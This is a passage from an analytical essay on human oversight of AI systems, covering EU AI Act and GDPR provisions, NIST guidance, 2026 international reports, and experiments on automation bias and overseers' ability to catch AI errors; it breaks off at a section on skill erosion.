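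The provider must build the system so that it enables the person overseeing it to understand it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The word "enables" obliges the provider to make these things possible, but it doesn't oblige anyone to show that the overseer can do them.

In the text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, understanding an AI system means knowing its relevant "capacities and limitations" and being able to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A provider can explain the limitations it knows about, for instance by telling a grid operator that the dispatch system is less reliable in ice storms. Unexpected performance is harder to prepare for because no manual describes it. To notice an odd instruction, the operator has to know how the grid normally behaves, and she learns that from running it.

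Under Article 14, the operator should also remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that this clause puts the burden on providers, although automation bias also depends on design and context, and the organisation using the system controls much of the context. They also doubt that anyone can enforce a duty of awareness. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning, but not whether the operator has it in mind while working. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

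Awareness may also be the wrong remedy. Endsley's review found that people judge their own situation awareness poorly, and an operator who knows about automation bias may still not notice when she is giving in to it. The wording also leaves unclear whether the system's failure to report a fault counts as "output".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the human overseer be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for doing so. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a practical guide, takes this to call for explanations suited to the overseer's expertise rather than the developer's. That seems right, since a grid operator has little use for a description of a neural network but does need to know whether "reduce output at station 4" is a response to a fault or to a price.

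The override clause lets the overseer decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output. The same guide says that the overseer should be able to do this without escalating to a manager, and that the organisation should record each override. An automatic log would avoid most of the problem that Sterz and colleagues see in compulsory reports.

Finally, the person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it. The copy of the Act published by activeMind.legal refers to "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is easy to picture for a machine that cuts metal, but a power grid still needs dispatching after its dispatch system stops. Stopping that system is safe only if the crew has a fallback and can carry it out, an ability that isn't on the Act's list.

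The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in policing and border control. This rule comes closest to the idea that checks should be independent, but it is only a partial safeguard because both people may be looking at the same blurred photograph.

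The Omnibus seems to have changed when these abilities become compulsory, but not the abilities themselves. The practical guide still lists all five. In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the main changes as new deadlines, clearer powers for supervisory authorities and mechanisms for legal clarity, with the Act's risk-based approach unchanged.

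### Who has to be competent

The Act also places duties on the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which it calls the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. These duties follow the same postponed dates. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for businesses, suggests that for a recruiting tool this could mean personnel staff trained in algorithmic decisions, an override for every automatic rejection, and a record of all decisions.

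Article 26 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. The competence and training it requires give the overseer epistemic access, and the authority it requires gives them causal power. It does not directly address boredom or bad intentions, though an employer could read "support" to include manageable shifts.

The Act doesn't specify what the competence is for. Suppose a new employee has taken a course on the dispatch system but has never dispatched power without it. She may be competent to supervise the system on an ordinary day but unable to take over when it fails. A strict regulator could argue that she therefore lacks the "necessary" competence, while a lenient one could accept her course certificate as sufficient.

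Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, covers many more people because it includes staff who use any kind of AI system, such as an office chatbot. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes the original duty as ensuring adequate AI competence among staff and others who use a system for the organisation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on governments to encourage AI training.

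The final text is a compromise. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026 with the rest of the Omnibus. AI Campus, a German learning platform, welcomes the result as pragmatic. The practical loss may be small, since the old wording asked organisations to ensure literacy only "to their best extent". Still, the one duty in the Act that concerns ordinary workers now requires an effort rather than a result, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

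### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The usual example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

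A bank could try to get around the word "solely" in Article 22 by employing someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in 2018, writing that human involvement must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Having a clerk approve the result therefore doesn't necessarily take the decision out of Article 22.

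These tests are based on what the reviewer does, which makes them better than a test of whether there is a reviewer at all, but they are difficult to apply from outside. If a reviewer changes one refusal in a thousand, she may be approving the rest without examining them, or the system may be nearly always right. A regulator can tell the difference only by examining the cases, ideally including some that the system got wrong. The GDPR also applies to one decision at a time. It protects an applicant from an unexamined refusal, but it doesn't address whether the bank could still assess loans if the scoring system were unavailable for a month.

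### Green's two criticisms

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and identifies three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. A third group calls for "meaningful" human involvement, for instance by requiring officials to understand the algorithm.

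His first criticism is that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies require. They defer to poor advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. His second is that the policies do harm by reassuring people. A government can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, point to the official who has the last word, and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame. This is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", except that here the law creates it. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea".

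Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process.

The AI Act, which became law two years later, partly addresses these criticisms. On the first, it names automation bias and requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. Its provisions on the second are stronger. A high-risk system must meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and data whether or not a person watches it, so the overseer can't serve as an excuse for a system that fails them. But no provision requires evidence, before a system goes into use, that real overseers catch its errors, which was Green's central demand. His study is limited to government algorithms and to the text of policies, which may differ from what agencies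 do.

### NIST's voluntary framework

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14. Its main general reference is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023.

The framework gives more guidance than the AI Act on what happens after someone presses the stop button. One provision calls for organisations to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, and people who understand that they are responsible for doing so. Another calls for monitoring plans that include appeal and override, incident response, recovery and change management. A third calls for contingency processes in case a supplier's high-risk system fails, as when a hospital loses a shared model. The AI Act's article on robustness mentions backup plans, but only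 as one way a provider may achieve robustness.

Together, the NIST provisions touch on every part of resilience, but they are easy to satisfy on paper. The framework sets no recovery time and doesn't specify who would do the work while the system is down. A hospital could write "clinicians revert to manual reading" in its plan even if half its clinicians had never read a scan without AI.

### Autonomy and resilience in three international reports

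Three international scientific reports published in 2026 discuss both how AI affects people's judgement and how societies can cope when AI fails. They are not binding, but they matter here because governments commissioned or convened them and because they show how far official thinking connects the two subjects.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers autonomy under risks (section 2.3.2) and resilience under risk management (section 3.5). It defines autonomy as a person's capacity for self-rule, which depends on competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation. People may lose competence when they hand their thinking to AI (one of the report's examples is a colonoscopy study) or when automation bias discourages them from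 checking its output.

The resilience section sorts measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. It lists "human-in-the-loop design" under absorbing, as a way to maintain critical functions when AI systems fail. This measure depends on people being able to keep services going, and the section on autonomy describes how they could lose that ability.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues connect human oversight and resilience in a single passage. They report that some researchers argue worse decision-making skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors and weaken the accountability of institutions over time. They call such society-wide effects "highly speculative" and add that nobody yet has good methods for detecting them. This official assessment is therefore cautious about something close to the claim that resilience depends on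 human judgement. However, they say that evidence of automation bias in individual tasks has accumulated.

They are no more confident about the remedies. They find little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work in an AI context, and their examples come from dangers that didn't involve AI. On the evidence they review, a government can't be sure either that critical services are losing human skills or that putting people in the loop would protect those services.

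The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly set up, published its preliminary report in July. Section 3.6 groups autonomy with culture and child safety. It covers AI companions, the use of chatbots for mental health advice, and languages that AI serves badly. It describes overreliance as a danger of chatbots designed to keep users engaged, but doesn't discuss how overreliance might affect a hospital or a power grid.

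The Panel makes that connection in its next section, on governance, where it argues that a country's capacity to govern AI depends partly on how people use AI, because use affects skill and reliance. Standard measures miss this because they count inputs such as investments, training programmes and institutions. If a health ministry doubled its training budget but its doctors became worse at diagnosing unaided, these measures would still record an improvement. The Panel also states that human oversight "is not operationalized as a measurable requirement". Like the Safety Report, the Panel can't yet trace how individual use leads to social outcomes, because existing studies look at single points in time and miss the cumulative effect.

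The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is a research agenda from a meeting that Singapore hosted in May. The 2025 edition had three pillars: risk assessment, development and control. The new edition adds societal resilience, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunctions show that prevention isn't enough. Its goals in section 4 include preparing for biological and cyber threats, reporting incidents, improving AI literacy and helping institutions recover from disruption. The contributors use "literacy" mainly to mean the public's ability to avoid manipulation by propaganda, scams and fake content. The goals don't include keeping people able to do essential work without AI.

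In Section 4, the contributors warn that developers' increasing use of AI to check the safety of other AI could weaken their understanding of how their own risk management works. The contributors also cite Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, but the remedies they list there are new institutions for AI agents, such as reputation and contracting systems, rather than ways to keep human work necessary.

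A companion report covers human oversight of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. Its contributors accept that nobody can approve every step of a long task. They recommend human decisions at chosen points, much as Singapore's own framework for agents does. They also recommend "graduated autonomy", which means relaxing the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. However, the evidence for relaxing them concerns only the agent. If Endsley's conundrum is right, overseers could perform poorly even when the agent performs well. A more careful version would test both the agent and its overseers before removing a checkpoint.

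The three reports overlap, so they are not three independent opinions. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. The Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, and the resilience section of the Consensus names the Safety Report's resilience section as its counterpart. If all three overlook the same thing about human skill, that may count for little more than the same gap in one report.

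### Whether anyone must keep the competence up

Under the AI Act and the GDPR guidelines, an employer can't comply by assigning just anyone to oversee an AI system. It is less certain whether that person has to stay competent. Article 26 requires overseers who "have" the necessary competence, and a court could take this to mean for as long as they hold the job, which would imply refresher training. But the article sets no training interval or test, and it doesn't mention performance without AI. The revised Article 4 makes it less likely that anyone could derive a test from its AI literacy duty.

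NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations define, assess and document processes for the proficiency of operators and practitioners. This goes further than the European provisions on overseers, which do not mention assessment. However, the framework is voluntary, and the proficiency it describes concerns the AI system's performance and trustworthiness, so an operator could pass such an assessment without showing that she can run the grid by telephone without the system.

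The Safety Report mentions periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills", exercises that check whether staff notice when an AI system's advice is wrong. It attributes these suggestions to researchers and makes no policy recommendations. Testing whether staff could do the work themselves would take a separate exercise with the system switched off.

Much will therefore depend on how regulators check compliance once the high-risk rules apply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take more resources and must be adapted to each workplace. It also raises the question of when to repeat a test. A test should be repeated when the system is updated, and also after a long period in which the overseer has had nothing to correct.

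If compliance is judged by a checklist, a company might pass by showing a stop button, a paragraph on automation bias and a training certificate, even if nobody had ever seen its overseer catch a mistake. The UN Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness, so this outcome is quite likely, though not inevitable. Technical standards will fill in much of what Article 14 leaves open, and Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. A standard could, for example, require an employer to insert faulty instructions into a simulated shift and count how many the operator stops.

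## Experiments on whether people notice when AI is wrong

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run laboratory experiments to test how often people catch faulty advice from automated systems. In the standard experiment, participants make a series of decisions with a system's help. The researchers know the right answers and decide in advance how often the system will be wrong. They then count how often participants follow wrong advice (overreliance) and reject right advice (underreliance).

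Researchers need to count both the wrong recommendations that participants reject and the right ones. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a participant rejects all 20 of its wrong recommendations but also 40 of the right ones. The first count alone would make her look like an ideal overseer, but she ends up with 60 correct answers, 20 fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation.

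A good experiment also measures how well people do the task without AI, because someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis from the system might have made the same mistake alone.

### From cockpits to mammograms

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to fly a simplified flight simulation while watching gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

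Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Airline pilots also made both kinds in a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998. Their commission errors included shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

Doctors make similar mistakes with medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a rating, supposedly suggested by a new AI product, on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced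 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

This may be a problem with advice in general. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues describe, inaccurate diagnostic advice made physicians less accurate at interpreting chest X-rays, whether they believed the advice came from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital therefore wouldn't solve the problem by replacing the AI system with a colleague, although a colleague's mistakes wouldn't be repeated at many other hospitals at once.

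### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a system with that error rate, and a better system's errors would be rarer, which makes them harder to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop each search sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

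The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

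A more reliable system can still be safer, even if people miss a larger share of its errors. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 7% of tools when there were 50 per 100 pictures and 30% when there was only 1, so the number missed per 100 pictures fell from 3.5 to 0.3. The same would apply to an AI system whose errors became 50 times rarer while each became about four times as likely to be missed. But a catch rate measured in a laboratory, with errors in every third case, is probably too optimistic for a workplace where the system errs once in a hundred cases. How much too optimistic is hard to say, because a wrong recommendation may be easier or harder to spot than a tool in Wolfe's pictures.

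### A heart-sound system that gradually fails

Most experiments keep the system's reliability constant, but real systems can deteriorate, for example after a faulty update or when a hospital starts to see different patients. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice such a decline.

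The 48 participants listened through headphones to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system also classified each recording, and the researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10, and none of the last 10. In that final block, the sound wave shown on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI recommendation first. The other half classified each recording themselves, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

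With the AI system's help, participants classified about 81% of recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants rejected 58% of them, compared with the 50% they would have rejected by flipping a coin. The unaided answers of the group that judged first did not get significantly worse from block to block, so the recordings hadn't become harder. From the second block on, participants corrected some of the failing system's errors but adopted others, which made them more accurate than the system but less accurate than those unaided answers.

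Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 mentioned this. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

The group that judged first also became less confident in its unaided answers, though they were as good as before, and this confidence fell sooner than its trust in the AI system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system. Self-doubt is a reasonable reaction to a single disagreement. If a physician is right 80% of the time and the system 96%, the system is much more likely to be right when they differ.

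She could have learned more from a series of disagreements. If her errors are independent of the system's, she should disagree with a 96% accurate system on about 2 recordings in 10. In the four blocks of this trial, she would have disagreed on about 3, 4, 5 and 8. That rising count was the evidence that the system was failing. It is hard to keep track of while listening for a murmur, but a computer can do it easily. Schlicker and colleagues likewise conclude that hospitals and developers, who can track a system's output across many patients, should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions.

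The 48 "physicians" included 18 final-year medical students and only 11 experienced doctors. The trial found no effect of experience, but with so few experienced doctors it could have missed a moderate one. All participants completed the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so their effect can't be separated from that of a system that was always wrong.

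### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing" techniques are meant to make people think about a system's recommendation instead of simply accepting it. One such technique is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the system's. Schlicker and colleagues found that this didn't help, contrary to their preregistered prediction. In the last block, the group that judged first was right on 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first.

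It is uncertain whether judging first did any harm. The two groups changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks, but each had only 24 people, and individuals varied a lot. For the last block alone, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that judging first has no large benefit under these conditions, but weak evidence that it does harm.

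*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known result in favour of cognitive forcing. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw the advice with a simple explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or click to request it. According to Liu and colleagues, these forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the simpler ones, but participants liked them less.

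The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The 2021 result combines three forcing designs, only one of which required people to make their own judgment first. The meal planners could also examine an explanation, so extra thought could expose a bad recommendation. The physicians saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal". They could replay the recording after forming their own view, but they could not examine the system's reasons.

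The advertised accuracy may matter even more. Judging first gives a person an opinion of her own, but no reason to prefer it to the opinion of a system advertised as 96% accurate. If this explanation is correct, judging first should work better when people also get feedback on who was right. The heart-sound trial can't test this because its published procedure includes no such feedback, but a trial that varied the advertised accuracy and the feedback separately could.

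Having people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer leaves a record of their own judgment, even if it doesn't improve the final answer. The physicians' unaided answers stayed about as good as before while their final answers got worse, so a hospital that stored both could have seen the difference grow. This supports the proposal by Amoei and colleagues that clinicians record their own diagnosis first, though more as a way to monitor the system than to correct each case.

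### Answers from a chatbot

People who use a general chatbot often have no opinion of their own to compare with its answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading a task to a tool such as a calculator, because someone who surrenders also stops evaluating the result.

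The three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. Participants answered reasoning questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious answer that is wrong and a correct one that takes some thought. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot and did so on more than half of the trials. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others.

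In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The difference between the two conditions had a Cohen's h of 0.81, and psychologists usually count 0.8 as large. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback on each question. These changes affected overall scores, but the pattern remained. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence followed the chatbot more.

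These numbers don't show that using the chatbot was a mistake. If the same gains and losses held for any mix of right and wrong answers, access to it would raise average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40). They also don't show how closely people checked the answers. Someone who checked a wrong answer and failed to find the flaw would get the same score as someone who copied it without reading it. The third experiment is more troubling, because participants had a reason to check the chatbot and regular evidence that it made mistakes.

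The effect on confidence is the opposite of the effect in the heart-sound trial. This may be because many physicians had formed a view, which the system then contradicted, while a chatbot user who starts without a view gets an answer along with an argument for it. The chatbot user's situation is probably worse for oversight, since a person who feels unsure may at least ask a colleague.

The way an AI system helps people may also affect whether they notice its later errors. The psychologist Nicolas Spatola has compared systems that give direct answers with systems that support people's own deliberation. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), an essay on his research, he reports that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on the system were worse at detecting even obvious errors when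 it later gave wrong guidance. The essay gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. The finding would fit the mammogram experiment, where ten good suggestions came before the first bad one. It would also give employers reason to distrust early success, because a tool could speed up work in its first months while making its users less likely to catch its later mistakes.

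### Overseers who know about the fault

In the experiments described so far, participants had to discover that the advice was wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied people who had received a warning. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

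One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for gender and nationality.

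The warning made no difference to how often people followed the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that people followed it in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. Human oversight did not prevent the generic system from discriminating. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Before the task, 60% of the professionals had said they preferred German applicants, and professionals of each nationality tended to prefer applicants of their own.

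The Commission's research blog has described these results in two ways that can both be true, though they seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. Someone who ignored the advice and picked one of two applicants at random would still agree with it about half the time, so a 55% agreement rate is far from blind obedience. The professionals mostly followed their own judgement, which was also biased.

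This experiment therefore provides little evidence about automation bias. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these overseers had epistemic access and causal power, but many lacked fitting intentions. The payments may have contributed, because a system that uses gender and nationality can predict performance better. The generic systems were right about 91% to 92% of the time and the fair ones 84.5%, although the researchers had no separate test data to confirm this. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An overseer who is told only that a system may discriminate still doesn't know which recommendations to reject, or whether her employer will support her if she rejects them.

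Warnings may also fail when an AI system is simply inaccurate. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound operators, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

### Whether the pair beats either one alone

Employers often need to compare how well a person does with AI, how well the same person does without it, and how well the AI system does alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured all three. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI system, but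 adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI system was better.

Their experiments date from 2020 to 2023, mostly before people worked with chatbots. Later studies have not been much more encouraging. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025), the economist Alex Moehring got disappointing results when he gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

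*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tries to explain when combining human and AI judgment fails. One possible cause is "correlation neglect", which means mistaking agreement between two sources for independent confirmation. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, and an AI system reports pneumonia because of the same shadow. If she treats its report as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice, and it may outweigh a normal blood test that should have changed her mind.

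Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turned this into a mathematical model. A person who ignores the overlap completely decides according to this sum:

```
combined evidence = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence
```

Evidence is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. A trust of 1 means that she gives the AI system's evidence full weight, and the overlap is the share of that evidence she already had. In the model, a weak AI system makes such a person less accurate than she would be alone if the overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2, which is one half at full trust. A strong enough AI system still improves her accuracy, but as the system gets stronger, it eventually becomes more accurate alone than with her.

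Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used 2,199 answers from 315 workers, who first answered alone and then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller model Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Even so, workers gave the AI system's evidence only about 28% of the weight that a perfectly rational person would give it.

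At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% before a weak system did any harm, and Kong and colleagues estimated it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Their data also ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely. Even a person who trusts the AI system fully and ignores all overlap can lose at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone, according to the model's formula. MIT's announcement, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), by Adam Zewe, opens with a warning that people who don't notice the overlap will perform worse. The model predicts this, but these workers' actual problem was that they trusted the AI too little.

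GPT-4o alone was right on 88.4% of questions, and workers using it were right on 85.1%. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they followed the model 70% of the time. A simulated rule that followed it about 92% of the time was right on 87.7%. With Llama, the weaker model, workers were about as accurate as the model alone and beat the simulated rule by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues think the workers did better than the rule because they could read and judge the model's reasoning, while the rule used only numbers.

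The GPT-4o result fits the 2024 meta-analysis, since the AI system was better than people alone and the combination did worse than the system. The heart-sound trial fits only in its first block, where participants scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, people working alone were better than the system, so the meta-analysis would lead us to expect the combination to do best, but it did worse than people alone. These physicians had no reliable way of knowing that they had become the better judges, and had been told the opposite. The newer work therefore suggests that people need both to be better than the system when it fails and to know that they are.

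The ChatBench data and the experiments on cognitive surrender suggest different remedies. A campaign to make people more sceptical of AI would have helped Shaw and Nave's participants when the chatbot was wrong, but it would have led the ChatBench workers to give fewer correct answers. Both groups needed to trust the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is harder to teach than general trust or general suspicion.

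### What short laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these participants had little at stake. A crowdworker who got a physics question wrong lost a few cents at most, and no patient's care depended on the answers about heart sounds. Higher stakes might make people more careful. Shaw and Nave's third experiment was a small test of this, but its bonus for correct answers is a poor substitute for the fear of killing someone. High-stakes work also comes with conditions that make oversight worse, such as fatigue, interruptions and a queue of waiting patients. Laboratory experiments can't show which of these effects is larger.

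Trained staff also have more ways to check an AI's answer. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, look at earlier results, order another test or ask a colleague. Physicians in the heart-sound trial could only choose between "normal" and "abnormal". They couldn't report a fault or take the system out of use, which are what an overseer most needs to do when a system is failing across many cases. The trial measured whether physicians corrected individual errors and, afterwards, whether they had noticed the decline, but not whether ward staff who noticed it would have acted.

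However, planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Schlicker and colleagues chose which recommendations would be wrong and kept the difficulty of the recordings similar across blocks. A real system tends to fail on cases that people also find difficult, as Amoei and colleagues describe for mammograms, so an overseer may be least able to correct it on the cases where it fails most often.

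An hour-long experiment can't reproduce years of working with a system that is nearly always right. Over those years, people may become more complacent or learn exactly where the system is weak, and they may lose some of the skill they need to check it. Many kinds of work haven't been studied in such experiments at all. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that nobody has yet given ultrasound operators deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan, where the operator moves the probe and decides what to look at next.

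The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. They show that trained people can follow advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them, and can fail to notice that a system has stopped working. A hospital can't use the 58% from the heart-sound trial as an estimate for its own cardiologists. It would have to test them on its own system, at roughly the error rate they normally face.

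## Studies of what happens to skill over time

Bainbridge predicted that automation would take away the practice that overseers depend on. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies this to AI and argues that the better a system gets, the less able people may become to catch its mistakes. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become less able to sense when a clause is missing. It claims that many overseers already couldn't do the work without AI, but gives no measurements.

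### Three ways to end up without a skill

The oversight paradox combines three effects. A radiologist may lose a skill she once had. A trainee may never acquire it, because the system did the work she would have learned from. Or a radiologist may keep the skill but stop using it, because she expects the system to point out abnormalities. Any of the three could lead someone to miss a tumour when the system is down, and the error alone would not show which one was responsible.

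Losing a skill, failing to acquire one and merely not using one require different evidence. To show that people lose a skill, researchers have to test the same people without AI before and after a period of using it, and rule out other explanations for any decline. To show that people fail to acquire a skill, they have to compare learners who trained with AI and learners who trained without it, testing both groups without AI. A skill that people have merely stopped using should come back soon after the AI system is gone, or once they have a reason to concentrate, whereas a lost skill would take retraining.

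### The Polish colonoscopy study

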